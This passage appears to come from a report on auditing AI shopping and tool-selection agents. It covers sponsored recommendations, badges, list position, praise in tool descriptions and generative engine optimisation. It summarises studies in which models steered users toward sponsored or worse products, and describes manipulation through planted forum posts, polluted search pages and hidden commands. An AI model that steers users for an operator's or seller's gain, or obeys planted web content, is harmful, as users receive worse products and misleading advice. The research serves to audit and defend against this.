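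Li ran 40 such cases with simulated users, with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol writing the questions. With a neutral instruction, the second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. Telling gpt-6-sol that the platform would benefit from a sale, while asking it to stay helpful, changed none of the choices. Explicitly telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the figure to 70%. The simulated user ended up with a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none.

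A judge model evaluated 20 of the manipulated conversations and rated the recommendation consistent with the user's answer in all of them, but on a separate measure it flagged the questions as one-sided. An auditor should therefore check whether the agent asked about the main differences between the products, as well as whether its advice fits the answers. Li's cases all follow one simple template with invented preferences, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how common it is.

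### Whether the models only followed instructions

The travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, from View from the Wing, objects that the flight test shows only that language models follow instructions, which is good for safety. It adds that the test isn't evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals steer their users. The second point is correct, because Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsor instructions themselves and didn't examine the ads that live products show.

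The first point also partly applies to the basic flight recommendation. Wu and colleagues reply that their prompts only encouraged the models, so a refusal reflects the model's default rather than disobedience. But asking the agent to guide customers towards sponsors makes the operator's wishes fairly clear, and an agent that recommends the sponsor is doing what it was asked to do.

The prompt asked for promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit, so obedience doesn't explain why the models promoted payday loans. No prompt asked them to hide a sponsorship, either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini also disobeyed a direct instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

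Another objection in the blog post is that the cheapest flight may not be the best one, since a wealthy traveller might pay more for Emirates. Some would, but sponsors were chosen at random, so the better airline was as likely to be the cheap one as the expensive one. A preference for better airlines therefore can't explain the average of 64.1% for richer users.

If models mostly follow instructions, the operator's contracts matter more, because they can determine what the agent tells the user. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that companies that train or deploy agents should owe users a duty of loyalty. These companies would have to act in the user's best interests within the task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. An operator under that duty couldn't defend a bad recommendation by saying the model had followed instructions.

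In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard would accept either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. The second is easier to achieve, since it needs only a clear notice. But an agent that leaves out the payday lender would help the user who needs money for insulin much more than a notice would.

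### Newer models

The most recent models in the original test, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, date from late 2025. Their makers have since released newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent will do today. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had changed GPT-4o between the two studies, because it favoured the sponsor less often than the original results implied.

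Researchers have run the same test or a related one on some newer models. In the replication, Qwen3.6-35B, released in April 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 73% of trials. Li's experiment used an even newer model, gpt-6-sol, to write questions, but it tested those questions and not the model's choice of product.

Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 open models released between August 2025 and August 2026 on bookings and purchases. Sponsorship appeared as a label on the platform's listings, and the agent was instructed to choose the cheapest option that met the user's requirements. The labels shifted its choices only slightly. The test doesn't show that newer models resist an operator who favours a sponsor, because the agent's instructions favoured the user.

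## Measuring how labels, list position and sales language change an agent's choice

Even when an agent's operator favours no sponsor, marketplaces award badges and decide the order of the listings the agent reads, and sellers write the descriptions. The agent may therefore pick a product because it comes first or because its page calls it world-class. Researchers can measure each effect separately by giving an agent the same choice thousands of times and changing a single detail.

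### The basic experiment

To measure the effect of a "Sponsored" label, an auditor can list the same headphones twice under two invented names, with the same price and battery life, and ask an agent to pick one. Over many trials, the agent should pick each listing about half the time. The auditor then adds the label to one listing and repeats the trials. If that listing's share falls from 50% to 38%, the label lowered it by 12 percentage points, since nothing else changed.

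The auditor must also vary the order of the listings, since many agents favour a particular position. Suppose an agent picks the first of two identical headphone listings 86% of the time. Once one of them is labelled, the agent might choose it in 75% of trials when it comes first and 5% when it comes second. The average across both positions is 40%, below the 50% expected without the label, so the label made the agent less likely to choose those headphones. An auditor who always put the labelled headphones first would see only the 75% and could wrongly conclude that the label helped.

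Changes in percentage points are hard to compare across experiments. In a list of eight equal products, each starts with a 12.5% chance of being picked and can't lose more than 12.5 points. Odds, the chance that a product is picked divided by the chance that it isn't, avoid this problem. A fall from 50% to 38% cuts the odds from 1 to 0.61.

### Eight products on a page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to run such experiments on shopping agents. The shop shows two rows of four products, taken from real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent receives a picture of the page and instructions to choose something that would suit a typical person, with no budget or other requirement.

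For each of the eight categories, the team generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three tags, which were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a warning that few items remained. In the October 2025 version of the paper, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

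With so many features changing at once, the team needed a statistical model to separate them. They used a conditional logit, which gives every product a score:

score = position effect + tag effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The chance that the agent picks a product is then

e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all eight products.

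Adding *β* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being picked by e^*β*. For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" tag has a *β* of −0.248, which multiplies the odds by 0.78. A product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time has odds of 0.111. The tag lowers the odds to 0.087, so the agent picks the product 8.0% of the time.

The table applies the same calculation to other changes, always starting from a share of 10%. The figures for price and reviews follow from the published coefficients.

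| Change to one listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled as sponsored. If the Birch carried the label, its maker could offset the effect by cutting the $95 price by about $8 with Claude Sonnet 4, $14 with GPT-4.1 or $11 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

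The shop's endorsement had a far larger effect. With "Overall Pick", a seller could raise its price by 92%, 65% or 138% in the same three models without losing sales. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badge at random, so the agents favored products with the badge even when it was undeserved. An auditor should therefore ask how a marketplace awards its badges. If the shop tends to endorse products on which it earns more, the agent will favor those products too, with no "Sponsored" label to disclose the shop's commercial interest.

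### Where a product sits on the page

The best position on the page also varied between models. An agent with no preference would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The published coefficients imply the following shares instead.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
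| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

A seller who paid for the top left position would do very well with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average with Claude Sonnet 4. These preferences can also change when a model is updated. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top row.

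Position still mattered when the team repeated the test with a plain text list, much like the tool results agents get from MCP servers, so the effect doesn't come from the layout of the picture. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the prompt also told them to prioritise price, they gave much more weight to price and less to "Overall Pick", but some of the position effect remained.

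Position matters most when the products are hard to tell apart, and agents sometimes miss small differences. In another test, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. GPT-4.1 also missed the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the saving was small. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes. An agent would probably still choose the Alder for its $16 advantage over the Birch, but it might pass over a pair that cost only $1 less in favor of one in a better position.

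The page in these tests had no product details to open, so the agents chose from information they could see all at once. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) studied agents that first decide which listings to inspect. They ran 7,000 sessions with five language models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people do. They were less likely to inspect listings further down, though this effect was weaker than in people. They also inspected listings in the middle least, a pattern not seen in people. This resembles a known weakness of language models, which tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

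Position affected which listing the models chose mainly when they used little reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing displays may come to matter more than its position. An operator that turns reasoning down to save money could therefore unintentionally make paid positions more valuable, so an auditor should test an agent at the reasoning level its users get.

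### When sellers rewrite their descriptions

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could sell more by rewriting its product description for agents. They recorded how often each shopping agent bought each product over 200 trials, then randomly picked one product per category from those that had made some sales. They gave a second AI model the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and had it rewrite the description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

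The rewritten products gained 2.7 percentage points on average with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of this came from six of the 24 combinations of category and model, where the gain ranged from 9 to 24 points. A mousepad, for instance, gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. In the other 18 combinations, the new text made no statistically significant difference. A seller can try a rewrite cheaply and keep it only if it works, so the average understates what a persistent seller could gain. But only one seller rewrote its text in each test, and some of the gain would probably disappear if its rivals did the same.

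These three models are now well behind the current ones. A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It gives the direction of the effects but not their size. As before, position affected each model differently, the sponsored tag lowered a product's chances of being chosen, the shop's endorsement raised them, and rewriting a product's description could increase its market share.

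### Praise in tool descriptions

Sales language can also affect which tool an agent chooses, as in the earlier example of two competing product search servers. In *Tool preferences in agentic LLMs are unreliable* (2025), Faghih and colleagues edited tool descriptions to claim that the tools were effective and actively maintained, and added examples of use. Haochuan Wang reports in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a paper unrelated to Cendyne's blog post of the same title, that the combined edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than ten times as often.

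Those edits mix several things together. One of the phrases tells the agent that the tool "should be called whenever possible", which is closer to an order than to a sales pitch. Wang wanted to know whether ordinary praise is enough, and built pairs of tool listings that share the same description of what the tool does. One of them might also have praise of four kinds:

- superlatives, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool";
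- popularity, such as a claim that many developers use it;
- authority, such as a claim that well-known software architects vouch for it;
- promised outcomes, such as "Leave your users delighted".

A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool can do. In the main comparison, neutral filler kept the two descriptions about the same length. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, then had to call one of the two tools. Every pair appeared in both orders.

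| What the description gained | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of praise | +44 points | +43 points |
| A superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | +7 | +24 |
| A promised outcome | +6 | +4 |
| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, nano picked the tool in 96% of trials instead of 53%. In the last row, a fact such as the resolution of a weather forecast helped a tool about as much as calling it world-class did. This may worry honest sellers more, because improving a forecast would help them with these models about as much as adding one adjective would help a rival.

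Order had an even larger effect. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first tool roughly 86% of the time, an advantage of about 72 points over the second. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Wang tested in earlier experiments, picked the second of two neutral listings in 79% of trials. Wang's main tests limited each reply to 64 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to reason before choosing. Given what Wadi and Ma found about reasoning, the same models might depend less on order if they had more room to reason.

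Praise can overcome a bad list position, at least with nano. Nano picked a praised tool 98% of the time even when that tool was listed second. When choosing between two plain tools, it picked the first 76% of the time. For mini, praise and first position gave about equal advantages.

### When praise beats the facts

If two tools do the same job, praising one changes which provider gets the business but doesn't harm the user. Wang therefore also praised tools that couldn't do the job. In some pairs, the praised tool didn't cover what the user asked about, such as a US-only weather service when the user asked about Nairobi. Neither model ever picked the tool that lacked coverage, whether or not it was praised.

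In other pairs, the praised tool had a numeric limit that was too small. Here praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The results varied a lot between applications:

| The user's task | Limits of the two tools | Nano's wrong picks, no praise | Nano's wrong picks, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 or 20 results | 8% | 68% |
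| Invite 40 people | 5 or 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 or 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |

Nano's choices on the file task were already guesses, perhaps because the task required comparing megabytes with gigabytes. Without that row, praise still raised the average error from about 4% to 41%, so its effect doesn't depend on the file task. Wang suggests that registries state limits in the units that people's tasks use, which would take little effort.

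Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and nano's 51% is based on just four applications and mini's 21% on two. The pattern is plausible, because "United States only" immediately rules out Nairobi, while a limit of five results sounds acceptable until the agent compares it with the request. For headphones, the pattern suggests that praise is unlikely to make an agent choose a wired pair for someone who asked for wireless, but might well make it choose a pair with 30 hours of battery life for someone who needs 35.

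### What the preregistered studies changed

Wang had earlier run exploratory experiments on a wider range of models, including DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model given the full comparison preferred a sales-heavy description to a neutral one, choosing it in between 68% and 95% of trials. But the sales text was also longer and included performance claims such as "fastest", so the models may have been responding to a claim about the tool rather than to the promotional tone. Wang had also chosen the subject areas because earlier runs showed large effects there, which tends to exaggerate the result.

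Wang preregistered the later studies, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Wang also removed performance words, such as "fastest", and the difference in length. Praise as a whole still worked, but promised outcomes fell from the second most effective kind to the least effective. The performance words had probably caused much of the earlier effect of promised outcomes.

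Wang also held back three subject areas until the analysis was final. In these, all four kinds of praise together still raised a tool's share by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests, but the held-back areas were too small to detect effects below about 16 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for heavy praise than for any one phrase.

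One weakness is that Wang stored the preregistration in the project's own repository rather than with an independent registry. The figures are also provisional, because a blind check by two people that the praise phrases make no factual claims was still pending. The main studies cover only two small models, and larger ones may be less influenced by praise in descriptions.

### Labels, warnings and structured fields

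Wang's exploratory experiments compared three ways to tell an agent about a commercial interest: a "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool, a three-star "commercial partner" rating, and a warning in the system prompt that some tools are commercial partners. The table gives the share of trials in which each model picked the promoted tool, which also had the sales-heavy description.

| Model | No disclosure | Label | Rating | Warning |
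|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 57% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 74% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 58% | 72% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 48% | 51% |

The label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models and hardly affected DeepSeek-V3. The warning changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices. The label probably affected more models because it identifies a particular tool, while the warning doesn't specify which tools it applies to. Even with the label, four of the five models picked the promoted tool more than half the time.

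These results cover three subject areas in which sales language had worked especially well, and the preregistered studies didn't repeat them. When Wang allowed for differences between subject areas, several of the effects, including the label's effect on Claude, were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The label had a much stronger effect in Wang's pairs than in the mock shop. It cut nano's odds of picking the promoted tool by about three-quarters, while the shop's tag cut a product's odds of being picked by between 13% and 23%. The models differed, and so did the information they had. Agents in the shop could weigh the tag against price, ratings and reviews, while those in Wang's pairs had little besides the label and the sales text.

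Structured fields make the facts easier to compare, rather than telling the agent who paid. For example, a registry might have a separate field for "maximum recipients: 3", a limit the owner's prose would mention in passing. Wang tested this in the preregistered studies with tools whose numeric limits were too small, and counted how often the models picked the tool that could do the job.

| What the agent read | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
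|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise for the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
| Fields, with the praise beside them | 75% | 87% |
| Fields only | 88% | 100% |

The rise from 49% to 88% comes from both adding fields and removing the praise. For nano, the fields added about 26 points and removing the praise added another 12. For mini, only removing the praise helped. Without praise for the weaker tool, nano chose correctly 84% of the time from ordinary prose. Fields are therefore mainly a defence against sales language, and a registry that can't restructure its listings could get much of the benefit by hiding the sales language from the agent while still showing it to people.

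Fields also made nano less dependent on order. When prose with praise described the tools, nano picked the capable one about 85% of the time if it came second and only 14% if it came first. With fields alone, it picked the capable tool about 98% of the time if it came second and 78% if it came first.

Wang's third recommendation is to randomise the order of listings. This would stop owners from buying or inheriting a permanent advantage and make first place worth less to advertisers. It wouldn't improve any single choice, because an agent that picks whatever comes first would pick at random. The registry also couldn't put the best tool where the agent is most likely to choose it. Randomising makes most sense when the tools are about equally good or the registry has no reliable way to rank them.

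None of these remedies works if the information is false. An owner can enter a false "maximum recipients: 500" in a field as easily as in a sentence, and Wang didn't test ways to verify it. Fields make verification simpler because software can test a stated limit, for example by sending an email to 120 test addresses, but it can't test a claim that a tool is "world-class".

### Why owners add praise and leave out labels

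Wang uses a simple model from game theory to show why praise spreads. If praise multiplies a tool's odds by *κ* and there are two equally good tools, an owner who adds praise while the rival doesn't gets a share of

*κ* ÷ (*κ* + 1).

For nano, *κ* is about 23, so an owner who alone adds praise gets 23 ÷ 24, or 96%, of the traffic. If the rival adds praise too, both return to 50%, and an owner who then removed it would fall to 4%. Each owner gets more traffic with praise whatever the other does, but when both add it, they have paid for copywriting and gained no traffic. By this calculation, praise is worth buying as long as it costs less than 92% of the value of half the traffic.

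Server owners can also earn more by leaving out an honest label. Suppose that an owner earns the $7.60 commission on the Birch and nothing on other products, and that GPT-4.1 would pick the Birch in 10% of requests without a label and 8% with one. Over 1,000 requests, the owner would earn $760 without the label and $608 with it, a difference of $152. The more a label reduces an agent's picks of the advertised product, the more the owner gains by omitting it. In Wang's test, o4-mini picked the promoted tool 34 fewer times in every 100 with the label than without it.

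The penalty also falls on the wrong sellers, because an agent can mark down only the ads it recognises. Pouryousef and colleagues found a sponsored label on 9.3% of the ads in their census. An agent that avoids labelled items would pass over the few advertisers who label their ads and might send their sales to others who don't.

A better position can be worth buying even if the product must be labelled as sponsored. In the mock shop, moving a product with a 10% share from the bottom row to the top and adding a sponsored tag would raise its share to roughly 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the tag, its share would rise to about 27%, 24% and 14%, so advertisers also have a reason to avoid the label if they can.

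One answer is to make hiding an ad cost more than it earns. If a directory's checks catch one hidden ad in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain, or $1,520 for every 1,000 requests in the example above. Removal from the directory could easily cost an owner that much. Another answer is to take the labeling decision away from the person who profits from it. A marketplace that sells its own ad space knows which items are paid for and can label them itself, although it may be tempted to make the labels hard to notice.

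Developers can also change how agents respond. An agent could penalize an item more for an undisclosed affiliate code than for an honest label, which would give the owner a reason to disclose, at least when the payment can be detected from the link. Or it could rank the headphones by price and battery life, ignoring the label, and then tell the user which ones were sponsored. Disclosure would then not lower an item's ranking, and the user could decide how much the payment matters.

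## Testing which sources an agent passes on to its user

An agent looking for commuter headphones may read reviews, news articles and forum posts as well as shop listings. It selects what to pass on to the user from all of these, so sellers have a reason to pay for the kinds of content it passes on.

### Three steps between a page and an answer

A page can gain or lose at three steps. The search tool has to retrieve it, the model has to select it from the retrieved pages, and the model then gives it more or less weight in the answer. Some answers involve no search at all. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance that an answer cites a page as

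P(cited) = P(agent searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved).

Suppose a review that praises the Birch turns up in 20% of searches for commuter headphones, and the model cites it half of those times. In a Swiss test by Schulte and colleagues that Martinez discusses, ChatGPT searched the web in 42% of trials. At that rate, the model would cite the review in about 4% of answers (0.42 × 0.2 × 0.5).

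An auditor with access to the tool results can tell whether the agent failed to retrieve the review or retrieved it but didn't use it in the answer. To measure how much the review affects the answer, the auditor can delete it from the context, rerun the request several times and compare the answers.

### How GEO began

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave generative engine optimisation its name. A search engine shows a ranked list, so a site's visibility is simply its rank, but an AI answer mixes several sources in one text. Their simplest measure of visibility is therefore the share of the answer's words that belong to sentences citing the site. A second version gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read:

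visibility = sum of (words in each citing sentence × e^(−sentence's position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer.

In an answer with four sentences of equal length, a citation in the first sentence counts about 2.1 times as much as one in the last.

The team collected 10,000 queries with the top five Google results for each, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an answer to each query from those five pages. A language model then rewrote one of the pages in nine ways, such as adding statistics, simplifying the language or making the tone more authoritative. The table shows some of the results on the position-weighted measure, scaled so that the five pages' shares add to 100%.

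| Edit to the page | Its share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% |
| Cite credible sources | 24.6% |
| Repeat keywords from the query | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%, and it is the main basis for the claim that GEO raises visibility "by up to 40%". Every page in the test was already in the model's context, so the result does not show whether a search would find the page, though marketers often repeat the claim as a general promise. The team also tested Perplexity and found gains of up to 37% on a measure scored by a language model, but they uploaded the pages as files, so this test skipped retrieval too.

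Because the shares add up to 100%, one site can gain share only if others lose it. When pages added citations to credible sources, the share of the page Google ranked fifth rose by 115%, while the share of the page ranked first fell by 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues present GEO as a way for small businesses and individual creators to regain some control over how AI systems use their work, and this result supports that view.

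### What later tests found

Later tests mostly found weaker effects from GEO. Martinez, Puerto and colleagues tried a range of edits across two tasks and six subject areas, and only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, none of them in question answering. The gains also shrank as more sites adopted the same edits.

Kim and colleagues restored the search step that most tests leave out. In their test collection of 171,003 documents, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to be cited. An edit can therefore increase a page's share of the answers that use it while reducing the number of those answers. A company that sells GEO services would miss this loss if it tested its edits only on pages already in the context. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) noted in September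 that most researchers still test this way.

In 252,000 trials with six models, Vishwakarma and colleagues found that relevance to the question and position in the context most influenced which page a model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates helped somewhat, while formatting hardly mattered.

There is less evidence from live search tools. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports an experiment in which researchers wrote about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed to get cited. One likely reason is that an invented concept has no competing pages, whereas a search for "best headphones under $100" has thousands.

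A seller can also easily overestimate how often an agent mentions its product if it tests by asking about the product by name. Sharma tested 112 start-ups and found that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name, but brought them up in only 3.3% of general queries about their type of product. An auditor checking the Birch's visibility should therefore ask for commuter headphones without naming it.

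### How a comparison article presents its products

Many AI answers about products rely on comparison articles, whose writers choose what to emphasise. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which Alhamoud presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes FramingBench, a test of how such emphasis influences AI answers. The test applies 19 techniques from communication and advertising research to the articles without changing the products' specifications. It covers ten types of product and seven models, including GPT-5.4.

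All seven models changed their rankings in response to framing. The strongest of 19 techniques put the chosen product first in 76% of cases; a typical technique did so less often. How far 76% exceeds chance depends on how many products an article compares, since a product picked at random would come first 50% of the time among two products and 10% among ten.

Unlike a product description, which comes from the seller, a comparison article appears to be independent, and its framing can sway an agent without any false statements. If the Birch's maker pays a review site to build its article around comfort and put battery life in a footnote, a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. An auditor can test the effect of the framing by reducing the article to a plain list of specifications and checking whether the agent still recommends the same pair.

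### The name on the source

A model's preference between sources can depend on the outlet's name as well as the text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or now dated, for "latent source preferences". In one experiment, models compared two news stories with the same content under different outlets' names and said which had higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong preferences, and these models tended to favour the same outlets.

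The team then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups coverage from the left, centre and right. Each model chose one of three articles, with the outlets' names shown, hidden or swapped. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. The models still often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

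Some of these preferences are sensible. When choosing between research papers, the models picked those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics but 19% of the time for computer vision. Others depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its full name and 53% when given its X handle. Newer models are also influenced by prestige. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), affiliations such as "Google DeepMind" reduced accuracy in selecting academic papers by up to 32.5% with Gemini 3 Pro.

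The same words may therefore be worth more to an advertiser in one outlet than in another. An auditor can measure the difference by putting an unknown outlet's name on a favourable review of the Birch and repeating the request.

### Which posts a model selects

Language models now choose social media posts as well. X ranks its feeds with Grok, and Bluesky offers a feed builder called Attie that runs on Claude. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave three models batches of 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. They used six prompts, ranging from "Rank these posts" to requests for informative or engaging content. The models read 540,000 posts and selected 54,000, though the paper describes all 540,000 as selections.

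All three models favoured polarising posts. Even with the neutral prompt, the posts they selected scored 0.21 higher for polarisation than the full batches, on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference for toxic posts depended on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose posts that were more toxic than average when asked for engaging content and less toxic than average when asked for informative content.

On X, left-leaning authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool and about 27% of those the models selected, while the share from right-leaning authors fell from 43% to about 39%. Pagan and colleagues say the selections "systematically invert the platform's political composition", but right-leaning authors still wrote more of the selected posts than left-leaning authors did. The models saw only the text of each post, so the source names that Khan and colleagues studied can't explain this shift.

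The study didn't include advertising. If the pattern applies to promotional posts, a seller could reach more people by starting an argument about wired versus wireless headphones than by describing the Birch. Real feeds also use likes, replies and each user's history, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### What an advertiser can buy

An advertiser can pay for coverage in an outlet that models tend to use as a source, for a place in a comparison article, or for forum posts. Chen and colleagues found that AI search relies heavily on third-party coverage. Martinez points out that their study had industry support and doesn't show that buying coverage leads to a recommendation.

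Forum posts are probably the easiest way to place advertising in an agent's context, because anyone with an account can write one. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected the top ten search results for each of 225 product queries in Chinese. Pages written by users, such as forum threads and blogs, made up 23% of all results but 52% of the first-ranked results.

The page listed first also had by far the most influence. Luo and Chen replaced a real brand with an invented one in a single retrieved page. The two most susceptible models recommended the invented brand in 27% of trials when that page came first, and in between 1% and 4% when it came anywhere from second to tenth.

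Sellers are already trying this on Reddit, which supplies content to OpenAI and Google for a fee. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a forum for people who experiment on their own health ("biohackers") accuse peptide and hormone-treatment sellers of covertly flooding it with posts meant for chatbots. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the campaign under the title *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI* describes other brands planting posts disguised as users' opinions.

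These reports document attempts but don't measure how many answers the posts changed. Experiments suggest such posts can work. Ground News' *A 13-Word Reddit Comment Can Trick AI Search Into Recommending Scams* summarises research by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and a colleague, who found that as few as 13 words of user-written text were often enough to steer an AI search agent. Models may also miss the manipulation. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), they sometimes recognised hidden commands but didn't consistently flag planted lists and FAQs, which look like ordinary web content.

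Bought posts can quickly lose their value. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported in August that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations had dropped, based on figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers. According to Return On Now, a marketing website, the share fell from an average of 3.83% in the three weeks to 7 August to 0.52% in mid-August. A headphone maker that paid for Reddit threads in July could have lost most of their effect on ChatGPT within weeks, without warning.

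A paid forum post is a sponsored placement, but it usually has no label or affiliate link that an auditor could use to identify it. The poster's history may help, for instance if the account praises the same product in ten threads and discusses nothing else.

### When optimisation helps the reader

Defenders of GEO can argue that much of it only makes good information easier to find. If the Alder's maker shows the 40-hour battery life only in a photograph of the box, an agent that reads only text may miss it. Stating the figure in the page's text helps the maker, the agent and the user.

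Martinez proposes four tests for telling this kind of optimisation from manipulation:

- The facts and their qualifications are still true after the edit.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs the user and gives the model no hidden commands.
- The page discloses its commercial interest and treats competitors fairly.

The Alder's new sentence passes all four. The planted Reddit posts fail the last one, even if everything in them is true. Aggarwal and colleagues tested edits that are harder to judge, because they had a language model add statistics and quotations without strictly checking that these were true.

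Researchers can also measure whether the answer stays useful. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures this alongside visibility. The defence seems right for edits that add checkable facts. If every headphone maker added such facts, none would gain an advantage, but agents would have better information. The defence is much weaker for framing, which can change a recommendation without telling the user anything new.

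### Warnings work worse than criteria

The simplest protection, telling the agent to be careful, can backfire. Luo and Chen told twelve models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources. Recommendations of brands invented for the study rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 24 points in the six closed models. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made the models notice a name they would otherwise have ignored.

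Telling the agent what criteria to use works better than telling it to ignore planted text. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price in choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48%. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), an instruction to rely on objective specifications did more to restore one model's normal recommendations than an instruction to ignore planted text, though neither restored them fully. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also recommends that users state their criteria, and that persuasive framing be removed from documents before the model reads them. It found the usual defences against hidden commands largely ineffective, presumably because framing contains no command to detect.

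This agrees with the flight test, in which a clear rule for choosing nearly eliminated the sponsor's influence. If a user asks for the longest battery life under $100, a comparison article is less able to make comfort the deciding factor. However, clear criteria can't add a product that the search didn't retrieve.

### Drawing on more sources and merging repeated claims

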